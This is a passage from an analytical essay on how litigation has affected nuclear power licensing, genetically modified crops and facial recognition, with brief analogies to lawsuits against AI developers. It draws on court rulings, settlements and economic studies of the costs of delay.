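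Opponents had more influence on the general rules. In 1970 and 1971, small experiments suggested that emergency cooling water might never reach an overheating reactor core. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and hurried out interim standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the standards vague, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories had similar doubts. The agency then held 135 days of hearings, which led to what its successor's history calls "small but important revisions" to the standards for every plant. The owner of Indian Point 1, near New York City, closed the reactor because a new emergency cooling system would have cost too much.

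The hearings are the best evidence that American opponents made reactors safer. Opponents did so mainly by getting experts to testify in public about a specific technical problem, which the hearings could have achieved without delaying any plant. A supporter of delay could reply that the Atomic Energy Commission held the hearings partly to keep the dispute from holding up individual licences, so the threat of delay may have improved safety even where actual delays did not.

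Something similar happened with the hot water that power plants discharge into rivers. Utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers or ponds, but they changed their minds when litigation, postponements and bad publicity began to look more expensive. By 1971, most new plants on inland waterways included cooling equipment. The threat of litigation had worked, but it mainly protected fish rather than making plants safer.

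The clearest changes to reactor sites came from protests before NEPA existed. In 1963 and 1964, opponents helped to stop a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, close to the San Andreas fault, and another in New York City. Neither was built at its proposed site, so nobody can count the lives saved. But a severe accident in New York City would have been so much worse than one in a rural area that moving the reactor was worthwhile even if the risk was small.

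In 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the reactor lost cooling water. The emergency cooling that opponents had argued about started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow to a trickle. The NRC and the industry had worried mostly about a large pipe breaking, not a small fault made worse by human error. The containment building held, and very little radioactive material escaped. Afterwards, without a court order, the NRC paid much more attention to how operators work.

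Long hearings could also miss serious mistakes, because extra time helps only if someone uses it to check the right things. Opponents began fighting the Diablo Canyon plant in California in the early 1970s, and the NRC licensed it in September 1981. Within days an engineer at the company discovered that it had used the wrong drawings to design some of the earthquake supports. The NRC then suspended the licence.

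### The risk of leaving a reactor off

If a reactor does not run, somebody usually burns more coal or gas, or goes without power. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied the closures that followed Fukushima. Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity almost immediately and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data to estimate how each power plant would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

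In their 2019 working paper, the economists estimate that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. The closures would have saved lives on balance only if the reactors had posed, for example, an 11% chance each year of an accident that killed 10,000 people, which is far higher than nuclear power's record suggests. In the version published in 2022, they estimate a total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from the deaths.

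The economists calculated these deaths from earlier research on pollution and mortality rather than counting them directly. They also assumed that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power without the phase-out, which is debatable because the same political movement supported both the phase-out and renewable power. Some of the blame belongs to the government's decision to keep burning coal, since it could have closed coal plants as well as reactors.

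*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, estimates that higher electricity prices after the Fukushima accident caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in Japan between 2011 and 2014, more than it attributes to the accident itself. Utilities had replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and raised prices, by as much as 38% in some regions. The economists compared 21 large cities and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. Critics can object that the government was also urging people to save energy, so some households may have turned down the heating for that reason instead.

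Neither study is about lawsuits. German politicians ordered the phase-out, and Japan's reactors closed for inspections and then had to meet the new safety rules. The whole Japanese fleet stood idle from September 2013 to August 2015, a total of more than 80 reactor-years. The injunctions at Takahama and Ikata covered about five and a half reactor-years, including some time when the reactors would have been off anyway, so judges were responsible for only a small part of any harm from the shutdown. But keeping a reactor off by injunction can cause the same kind of harm, and a judge who considers only the risk of an accident will overlook it.

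### NEPA after 2025

The U.S. Supreme Court made it harder to delay projects through NEPA lawsuits in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on May 29, 2025. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The board's environmental study ran to more than 3,600 pages, according to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). The D.C. Circuit still thought the board should have studied the oil wells and refineries that the railway would serve more closely.

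All eight justices who took part disagreed. Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) summarises the ruling that agencies do not have to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time and place, and that judges must give agencies substantial deference. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight, criticised judges for trying to micromanage agencies, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Even a faulty study no longer has to stop a project, because a judge can order more analysis and leave the approval in force, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out.

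The Calvert Cliffs plaintiffs would probably still win today, because the AEC had refused to consider whole categories of environmental harm. The outcome of the 2012 waste case would be much less certain. The NRC had studied leaks and fires, but the judges found its analysis inadequate, a question on which courts are now expected to defer to the agency. Judges today might also leave the rule in place while the NRC improved its analysis, and in that case the agency would not have to stop licensing.

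Three weeks after *Seven County*, the U.S. Supreme Court also limited who can challenge a nuclear licence in court. In *NRC v. Texas*, it ruled six to three that Texas and a local landowner could not sue over a planned storage site for used nuclear fuel because neither had become a party to the NRC's own proceeding. Opponents must therefore persuade the agency to admit them as parties before they can sue.

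Some reformers would exempt certain reactors from that process. *Why U.S. Nuclear Licensing Moves So Slowly* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes a report to a House of Representatives committee in which experts at Idaho National Laboratory suggest that existing law may let the Department of Energy authorise non-commercial reactors itself. In 2023 Congress had already set a two-year deadline for full environmental studies under NEPA and limited most of them to 150 pages.

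NEPA suits can still succeed when an agency skips a required study or ignores a direct effect of the project under review. This applies to federal permits for data centres as well as reactors.

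## Genetically modified crops: whether court victories lasted

NEPA also gave campaigners a way to challenge genetically modified organisms. American judges have found several times that an agency approved one without the environmental review the law required. Some of those rulings stopped planting for years, but the agency could usually complete the missing review and approve the same product again.

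### The first outdoor experiment

In 1982 two Berkeley scientists, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for permission to spray altered bacteria on potatoes and other crops. The natural strain helps frost form on leaves, and the scientists hoped their version would displace it and protect the plants. NIH's advisers narrowly supported a plan for six sites, then unanimously supported one for a single site. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin, sued with other groups in September 1983. A judge stopped the experiment in May 1984, a week before it was due to start.

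The D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) upheld that order. NIH had covered the danger of the bacteria spreading in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' application. The judges quoted a congressional report that described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk", which is also how many people see frontier AI. They treated the lack of a proper review as an irreparable injury in itself, so the groups did not have to show that the bacteria would probably do damage.

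The judges lifted a ban on NIH approving any other outdoor tests, because the agency might review those properly. Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but complained that the foundation had ignored NIH's invitation to comment before the approval. He thought it would be a "national catastrophe" if delays from lawsuits crippled genetic engineering.

NIH had power over the Berkeley scientists because their university took NIH research money. A private company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, got a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency for a similar test. The foundation sued again, but a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the permit in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

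The company and the university ran their tests in April 1987, almost three years after the injunction. The lawsuit caused only part of that delay. In 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended the company's permit because the company had injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission, and residents near the proposed sites also objected.

### Alfalfa

Alfalfa is a hay crop that American farmers grow on more than 20 million acres, mostly to feed cattle. Monsanto and its partner Forage Genetics engineered a variety that survives glyphosate, the weedkiller Monsanto sold as Roundup, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Bees carry alfalfa pollen from field to field, and organic growers feared that the new gene would get into their crops.

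The Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) decides whether farmers may plant an engineered crop freely. The dispute over its decision on alfalfa lasted eight years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2005 | APHIS approves the alfalfa without a full environmental study |
| Early 2006 | Farmers and environmental groups sue |
| February to May 2007 | A federal judge finds a NEPA violation, cancels the approval and bans new planting |
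| September 2008 | An appeals court upholds the ban |
| June 2010 | The Supreme Court lifts the injunction, but the approval stays cancelled |
| December 2010 | APHIS completes the full study |
| January 2011 | APHIS approves the alfalfa again, without conditions |
| May 2013 | An appeals court upholds the new approval |

About 3,000 farmers had planted the alfalfa before the 2007 ban, according to Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Decision in Monsanto case* (2010). The judge let them keep growing it under conditions meant to limit the spread of the gene. The ban lasted almost four years for everyone else.

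The Supreme Court ruled seven to one that the trial judge had gone further than necessary, although nobody disputed by then that the 2005 approval had broken the law. He had cancelled the approval, banned planting, and forbidden APHIS to approve even limited planting until it finished its study. The planting ban added nothing, because cancelling the approval already made it illegal to plant the alfalfa without the agency's consent. A judge should not issue an injunction when a milder remedy is enough.

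The order against limited approval did have a separate effect, but the justices thought it went too far. APHIS might have allowed planting only in areas far from other alfalfa, with wide gaps between fields, and the plaintiffs had not shown that this would harm them. If APHIS had allowed something more dangerous, the plaintiffs could have sued again. The justices also refused to presume that a NEPA violation justifies an injunction, a presumption close to the reasoning that had stopped the Berkeley experiment.

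Monsanto thus won in the Supreme Court but still could not sell its seed, because the approval for it remained cancelled. The nonprofits suing AI developers have no such approval to challenge, so they would have no protection left if an appeals court lifted their injunction.

The justices did accept that the farmers had standing to sue over the risk of contamination, because they would have to test and protect their crops even if no pollen reached them. Unlike the *Clapper* plaintiffs, who failed with a similar argument three years later, the farmers had evidence that the danger was real, based on how far bees fly and where their neighbours' fields were.

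APHIS found in its full study that keeping the alfalfa under regulation would be better for the environment. It also predicted that glyphosate use on alfalfa would rise from less than half a million pounds a year to more than 24 million. The agency still approved the crop without conditions, because it thought it had no choice.

In *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that APHIS had no power to keep regulating the alfalfa. The agency had power over the crop only because Monsanto had inserted the new gene using a bacterium that can harm plants. The law covers "plant pests", which injure plants or make them sick, and the finished alfalfa did neither. If its gene spreads to an organic field, it can ruin the farmer's business without injuring the plants. The judges acknowledged these harms but wrote that updating the law was "a job for Congress". The plaintiffs had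 won a four-year delay and a thorough study, but the study could not expand the agency's legal powers.

### Sugar beets

The sugar beet case began in 2008 and followed the same course, except that growers had already switched to the engineered crop, which was also resistant to glyphosate. Engineered beets covered an estimated 95% of American sugar beet land in 2010, and sugar beets supplied about 44% of the country's refined sugar, according to the Baking Business article *Court overturns ruling on sugar beet root stock*.

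Judge Jeffrey White ruled in September 2009 that the approval of genetically modified sugar beets violated NEPA. According to Earthjustice's *Court Rules in GMO Sugar Beet Case*, he refused the following March to ban the beets before his final decision, but hinted that he might later order growers to use conventional seed. In August 2010, after the Supreme Court had decided the alfalfa case, White cancelled the approval but declined to add an injunction, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack* (2010). Farmers could still harvest the beets they had already planted.

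APHIS soon gave four companies permits to plant seedlings that would later produce seed. On November 30, 2010, White ordered the companies to dig up the seedlings. He thought APHIS was dividing one process into steps to avoid studying the whole process, according to Earthjustice's *Federal Court Orders First-Ever Destruction of a GMO Crop*.

The order never took effect. In February 2011 the appeals court reversed it because "biology, geography, field experience, and permit restrictions" made irreparable injury unlikely, Courthouse News reported. The permits did not allow the plants to flower, so the plants could not pollinate anything. White was probably right that the agency was avoiding a full review, but the plaintiffs needed to show that these seedlings would harm them.

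Also in February 2011, APHIS allowed farmers to plant engineered sugar beets under conditions, a kind of limited approval that the Supreme Court's alfalfa ruling had left possible. The agency fully approved the beets in 2012. Growers never went a planting season without them, and they remained around 95% or more of the crop. The Agriculture Department had estimated that a ban would cut American sugar production by about a fifth because there was too little conventional seed.

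Beet growers were hard to stop because they had already adopted genetically modified beets before a judge ruled, and businesses may now be doing the same with AI.

### The federal rule that a court cancelled

In 2020 APHIS replaced its 1987 rules for engineered plants, under which it had treated most of these plants as possible pests until the developer showed otherwise. The new rule exempted plants that a breeder could have produced by conventional methods, and farming and environmental groups sued.

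In *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (2024), Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cancelled the whole rule. APHIS had argued since 2008 that it should use its separate power over "noxious weeds", which covers damage to farming and the environment generally and might have applied to the harms in the alfalfa case. The agency then dropped the idea without explaining why its earlier concerns no longer mattered. It had also based the exemption on a 1989 report's assumption that conventional breeding was safe enough, and ignored a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study that rejected it.

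Donato upheld the agency's decision not to require data from field trials, because on that issue it had discussed the contrary evidence and explained its view. He also cancelled the rule only from December 2, 2024, the date of his order. Developers had obtained exemptions for at least 99 plants by then, and he thought undoing them would cause chaos.

The ruling has lasted so far in that the older rules are back in force. But APHIS (2025) has since argued that it does not have to study the environmental effects of deregulating a crop. The agency says the law requires it to deregulate any plant that is no more of a pest than its ordinary counterpart, whatever the study might find. The same reasoning defeated the alfalfa plaintiffs in 2013, and the Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision now supports it. If judges accept the agency's argument, the groups will lose the kind of review they first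 won in 2007.

APHIS is also working on a looser replacement. It planned to publish an interim rule called "Regaining Lost Efficiencies for Products of Biotechnology" in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In a May 2026 request for comments, the agency wrote that its experience had "not revealed a materially different or distinct set of risks" in engineered plants, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Donato had asked for a better explanation of this kind, so a similar exemption could survive another lawsuit.

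Approvals have continued under the restored rules. In August 2026, the USDA deregulated an American chestnut tree engineered to tolerate blight (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*).

### Courts that held out longer

In Brazil, farmers planted genetically modified soybeans despite a court ban. In 1998 a consumer group, IDEC, won an injunction with Greenpeace's support that blocked Monsanto's glyphosate-resistant soybeans until their environmental effects had been studied. Farmers in the far south smuggled seed from Argentina, where it was legal, and by 2003 most of the soy in the state of Rio Grande do Sul was genetically modified.

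President Lula's government then faced a harvest that was illegal to sell and too large to destroy. It issued temporary measures that let farmers sell what they had grown and plant again, and in 2005 Congress passed a biosafety law that made the crop legal. Farmers later planted engineered varieties on nearly all of Brazil's soy land.

The injunction stopped legal sales for about five years, but its main effect in the south was that planting continued without supervision. Farmers can save seed from one harvest to plant the next year, so seeds are about as hard to recall as an AI model that people have already downloaded.

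A Mexican court order lasted much longer. In September 2013 a judge told the government to stop issuing permits to plant engineered maize while a collective lawsuit went ahead. Farmers, scientists and campaigners had argued that pollen from the new plants would damage Mexico's native varieties. Maize originated in Mexico, and small farmers there still grow dozens of types. Companies challenged the order repeatedly, and another judge tried to lift it in 2015, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in 2021. In March 2025 Mexico changed its constitution to ban the planting of engineered maize.

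The Mexican plaintiffs had several advantages over those in Brazil. Mexico had allowed only trial plots, so there was no commercial harvest to save and few farmers already grew the crop. Many small farmers supported the case. Presidents López Obrador and Sheinbaum also opposed engineered maize, so an official who wanted to issue permits would have had to go against both the court and the government. The 2013 order probably mattered most in its first five years, when the government still favoured the crop.

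The ban covers only planting, and Mexico still imports large amounts of engineered maize from the United States, mostly for animal feed. Mexico had restricted the use of this maize in tortillas and dough, but withdrew those restrictions in early 2025 after losing a trade dispute. The ban therefore burdens Mexican growers who wanted the seed, while livestock farmers can buy the same kind of maize from abroad.

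In the Philippines, court victories have been less stable. Bt eggplant has a bacterial gene that makes it toxic to a common caterpillar, so farmers need to spray less. Greenpeace and a farmers' network, MASIPAG, challenged its field trials in 2012. In December 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for them based on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious danger is a reason to hold back. The court also suspended new permits for engineered crops. The government issued new rules within three months. In July 2016 the court withdrew its ruling because the trials had ended before it decided the case.

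The government approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021 and Bt eggplant in 2022. MASIPAG and others sued again, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked both permits until the government could show that the crops were safe and that it had followed the law. Officials and the crops' developers appealed to the Supreme Court.

The lawsuit over India's genetically modified mustard has also lasted longer than the approval it challenges. In October 2022 the government approved the mustard, which the University of Delhi had engineered to make high-yielding hybrids easier to breed. Campaigners, one of whom had been in court over engineered crops since 2005, asked the Supreme Court to stop it, and the government agreed not to go ahead in the meantime. In July 2024 one judge ruled the approval invalid and another upheld it, so the plaintiffs had delayed the mustard without winning a majority,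 and the case went to a larger panel. Both judges told the government to draw up a national policy on engineered crops.

### Golden Rice and the cost of waiting

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries, so delaying the crop could lead to more deaths. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman's *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014) gives the best-known estimate, that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of the delay.

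The two economists used a model of a government that can approve a product now or wait. Approval is hard to reverse, and the government may learn more by waiting, so it should approve only if the benefits exceed the costs by a safe margin. India had not approved the rice, and the economists calculated that for this to be sensible, officials must have thought the costs were at least $199 million a year. They read this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

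Their figure for lost years is not wildly high. It is about 140,000 a year, roughly 6% of the 2.3 million healthy years that Alexander Stein, H.P.S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim (2006) estimated India was losing annually to vitamin A deficiency. The same researchers thought Golden Rice could prevent between 9% and 59% of that loss, depending on how many people ate it and how well it worked.

The weak point is the assumption that farmers could have grown Golden Rice from the early 2000s. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to move the trait into local varieties, and their leading candidate yielded less than ordinary rice in trials, so they switched to another. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argue in *Disembedding Grain* (2017) that these problems, rather than activists, delayed the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman's method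 cannot settle the dispute because it counts any cause of delay, including a plant that isn't ready, as a cost that officials perceived.

Supporters of Golden Rice can answer that strict rules also slowed its breeding, since each field trial needed permission. But no court was blocking the rice in India during that decade, so the 1.4 million years are not an estimate of the harm caused by lawsuits. The 2024 Philippine ruling is a much clearer case of judges keeping the rice from farmers who had permission to grow it. The harm from that ruling depends on how many children would have eaten the rice and whether they get vitamin A from other sources, such as capsules from health workers.

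The evidence for Bt eggplant is stronger because farmers in Bangladesh have grown it since 2014. In a randomised trial there, Akhter Ahmed and colleagues (2021) found that it raised yields by about half and reduced pesticide use. Because of the delay, Filipino farmers who would have seen similar results are missing out on larger harvests, and their workers are handling more pesticide.

### What the plaintiffs gained

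American plaintiffs made the government examine harms it had left out. The 2005 alfalfa approval contained no full study of contamination or of weeds that evolve resistance to glyphosate. When weeds survive glyphosate, farmers tend to spray more of it or add other chemicals. Contamination could make organic producers lose customers or pay for tests, as Harvard's Emmett Clinic argued in a brief for organic companies. The clinic wanted APHIS to limit where farmers could plant the alfalfa, which would have reduced those costs without banning the crop.

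Later evidence supports the worry about contamination. Stephanie Greene and colleagues (2015) searched roadsides in three western states in 2011 and 2012 and found the engineered gene at about a quarter of the sites where alfalfa grew wild. Some of those plants probably descended from crops that farmers planted before the 2007 ban.

When APHIS approved the alfalfa again in 2011, it imposed no separation distances and did not make Monsanto compensate organic growers, who still pay for most of their own testing and buffer strips. The plaintiffs got an accurate account of the problem and a temporary ban, followed by the same approval as before. A settlement that limited planting near organic farms might have served them better, and it would have harmed other farmers less than going four years without the seed did.

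### Buyers and lawmakers

Companies have dropped genetically modified crops without any court order because buyers refused them or seemed likely to. A company can appeal an injunction, but not a buyer's refusal. Monsanto gave up its insect-resistant potatoes in 2001, when McDonald's and other large buyers stopped taking them. It shelved its glyphosate-resistant wheat in 2004 after customers in Japan and Europe warned that they might stop buying American wheat.

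Buyers did not stop engineered sugar beets, perhaps because their sugar is identical to any other sugar, as noted in a trade statement quoted in Food Safety News' *9th Circuit Stops Destruction of GM Sugar Beets*. American farmers also adopted engineered varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soy land, but these crops mostly feed animals and shoppers seldom see them.

Lawmakers have made the final decision in most of the longer disputes. European governments approved no new engineered crops from late 1998 to 2004, and a 2015 law lets each country ban planting for its own reasons. In 2018 the EU's highest court sided with a French farmers' union and ruled that gene-edited plants, whose DNA scientists change without necessarily adding foreign genes, fall under the same strict rules as engineered crops. That ruling stood until June 2026, when, according to *EU passes gene editing regulation*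 (Davies, 2026), the EU adopted a regulation that makes approval easier for many such plants.

Lawsuits therefore had less influence than buyers and lawmakers on which crops farmers grow. They worked best when they preserved the status quo until somebody else decided, as in Mexico, and worst where farmers had already adopted the crop. A lawsuit can also help buyers decide for themselves. Natural Grocers, an American supermarket chain, challenged federal labelling rules that exempted highly refined foods such as beet sugar. The Agriculture Department now has until January 1, 2028 to address key parts of those rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*.

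## Facial recognition: whether narrow lawsuits changed how it is used

Facial recognition software converts measurements of a face into a string of numbers, called a faceprint, and compares it with stored faceprints. Most lawsuits against the technology have challenged a single use, such as tagging friends in photographs, selling face searches to shops or scanning crowds for suspects. Companies have often stopped the challenged use, while police forces have usually written better rules and kept using the technology.

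### How the Illinois law works

Many of the American cases come from Illinois because of its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/15*, a company that wants someone's faceprint or fingerprint must first tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. The act does not cover government agencies, or contractors while they work for Illinois state or local agencies.

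Under Illinois's *740 ILCS 14/20*, anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. A judge can also award legal fees and grant an injunction. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued because an amusement park had taken her teenage son's thumbprint. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she did not have to show any further injury. Federal courts apply their own standing rules, but plaintiffs can use state courts instead.

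A company that negligently took faceprints from one million Illinois users would owe them $1,000 each, or $1 billion in total. If it acted recklessly, it would owe $5 billion. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan gives rise to a new claim. If the company scanned each user ten times, it would then owe $10 billion for negligence or $50 billion for recklessness. White Castle, a hamburger chain that used fingerprints to identify its workers, estimated that it might owe 9,500 of them more than $17 billion.

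The legislature responded in August 2024 (Byte Back's *BIPA amendment bill signed into law*, 2024). A company that repeatedly takes the same data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, so liability for a million users falls back to between $1 billion and $5 billion. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to pending cases, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit holds that BIPA amendment applies retroactively*. One plaintiff, a railway worker, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans, worth up to $7.5 million under the old rule (Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*) and at most $5,000 under the new one. The amendment greatly helps employers, but a service with millions of users still has good reason to fear the law.

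### Facebook's face tagging

In 2015 Illinois users sued Facebook over a feature that suggested whom to tag in photographs. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $550 million, and it raised the amount to $650 million after Judge James Donato questioned whether the first sum was enough. About 1.6 million people claimed roughly $400 each. Facebook also agreed to delete the faceprints of Illinois users who didn't consent to the feature.

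In November 2021, nine months after Donato approved the settlement, Facebook announced that it would shut down its whole facial recognition system and delete more than a billion people's faceprints. The settlement had not required this outside Illinois. Facebook cited public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It was also under heavy political pressure that autumn because a former employee had leaked internal documents about the harm its products did. The lawsuit probably contributed to the decision by showing how expensive the feature could be, but it can't explain the timing by itself.

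The company's later conduct is better evidence of the law's effect. In October 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced a trial of a new use of facial recognition, to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces. It initially excluded Illinois and Texas, whose biometric privacy laws had each cost it hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

### Clearview AI

Customers can upload a stranger's picture to Clearview's search engine and get back other pictures of that person from public websites, with links to where they appeared. The company had given its software to more than 200 private organisations, and employees of Walmart and Bank of America were among those who ran searches, Business Insider reported.

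The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several other groups sued Clearview AI in May 2020 under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). In the *Settlement Agreement & Release*, which a judge made a court order two years later, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed to deny access to Illinois police and other state and local agencies in Illinois for five years, and to let Illinois residents block searches for their faces.

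The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* presents the settlement as proof that strong privacy laws work, while Clearview called it "a huge win" for the company (Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*). Both descriptions are reasonable. Clearview lost a whole market, and the order prevents it from returning unless the law changes or it meets BIPA's conditions. But three weeks before the ACLU sued, Clearview had told a court in an earlier BIPA case that it was cancelling its private accounts, so the ACLU's main achievement was to make that promise permanent.

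A clause in the settlement headed "No Other Limitations" leaves Clearview free to sell to federal agencies and to police in every state except Illinois. The company had to delete its old faceprints, but it may create them again from the same photographs while it works for government customers. The ban on serving Illinois agencies ends in May 2027.

Clearview still sells police the search that the plaintiffs objected to. Its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could be worth about $9.2 million over four years. Customs and Border Protection is paying $225,000 for a year's access, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. FedScoop reports that the deal covers 15 software licences. Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*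 that the Bureau of Indian Affairs also uses Clearview. The company had about 3 billion images in 2020 and now advertises more than 70 billion.

A separate class action sought money for everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Clearview couldn't afford to pay much, so it offered the class 23% of the company's value, then about $51.75 million. A judge approved the settlement in March 2025. If every American had claimed and the lawyers had taken nothing, Illinois residents would have received about 71 cents each and people in most other states about 7 cents. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

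Public Citizen opposed the Clearview deal, and its president, Robert Weissman, was one of the two class members who appealed. They objected that victims would profit only if Clearview continued the practices that prompted the lawsuit. Several state attorneys general also wanted an injunction, or at least a way for people in every state to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

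The appeals court cancelled the settlement on July 13, 2026, because nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people getting the smallest shares (Hamilton, 2026, *In re Clearview AI*). The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with paying in equity or leaving out an injunction, partly because the ACLU's earlier settlement had already dealt with the strongest claim for one. That settlement thus made it harder for later plaintiffs to ask for more.

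Some of the original plaintiffs had wanted to keep suing until Clearview went bankrupt. That might have worked, since investors and government contracts had "dried up" during the litigation, according to a court document quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. But a buyer might then have acquired the database, and the class would have received little or nothing, so plaintiffs who want to stop a company have different interests from those who want compensation.

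A British regulator may have a better chance of stopping Clearview from using people's faces. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that in October 2026 the company was still fighting a fine from the Information Commissioner's Office and argued that an order to delete data could end its business.

### Bridges and the British police

Police in Britain use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of everyone who walks past and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident supported by the civil liberties group Liberty, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned a shopping street in 2017 and a protest in 2018 while he was there. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal decided *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* in his favour on three of five grounds.

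| Ground | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private life: clear legal basis | Won | Officers had too much choice over whom to put on a watchlist and where to scan |
| Private life: proportionality | Lost | The effect on Bridges was slight compared with the likely benefits |
| Data protection impact assessment | Won | The force had wrongly assumed that its scanning did not breach the right to private life |
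| Data protection policy document | Lost | The law requiring the document came into force after both scans |
| Equality duty | Won | The force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex |

The force could fix all three faults by writing clearer rules, redoing its assessment and testing the software. But if Bridges had also won on proportionality, those changes might not have made the scanning lawful, just as similar changes might not have saved SyRI, the Dutch welfare system that failed in court because it did not strike a fair balance.

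South Wales Police stopped live scanning after the Bridges ruling and resumed about a year and a half later, in 2022, under a new policy. National guidance for police followed the same year. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or sex at the settings police normally used. The ruling led to better rules and a useful test, but it also helped other forces to expand, because they could see from it what a lawful policy needed to contain.

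The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, relied on such a policy when Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged it. Thompson, a Black community worker, had been walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when the cameras matched him to a picture of his brother. Officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

The claimants lost their challenge to the facial recognition policy on April 21, 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows scanning only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also sets out who can go on a watchlist. The judges thought these limits fixed the faults identified in *Bridges*.

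Thompson and Carlo argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion. They did not claim that scanning was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty, and Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow approach left significant questions unanswered. The Met adopted the policy in September 2024, four months after they began their challenge, so the case may have hastened the rules that later led the court to reject it. Carlo said they planned to appeal, and Big Brother Watch has been raising money for the appeal.

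The Met has expanded its scanning since it won. In a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). The force plans dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year (Foot, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, 2026). In November it also gave 100 officers handheld face scanners to try. That month, police in Norwich scanned over 7,000 people in their first operation without a match (Crow's Nest, *Norwich police used live facial recognition*, 2026).

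The government has promised a specific law on police facial recognition. Liberty wants the Met to pause its use of the technology until that law is in force, but no court has required a pause.

### Arrests in Detroit, fugitives in Buenos Aires

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after software wrongly matched his old driving licence photograph to security footage. He sued with the ACLU's help, and in June 2024 the city settled *Williams v. Detroit* for $300,000 and new rules. Police may not arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or put a matched person in a photo line-up unless independent evidence already links that person to the crime. The city must train its officers and review every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

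Detroit had already tightened its line-up rules in August 2023, just after another woman it had wrongly arrested filed a lawsuit. The suits best explain these changes because each rule addresses a mistake police made in one of the cases. Detroit still uses facial recognition, but the technology is now less likely to put an innocent person in jail.

Officers elsewhere may also be held liable for such mistakes. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity to a detective who had arrested an innocent man solely because of a face match, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026).

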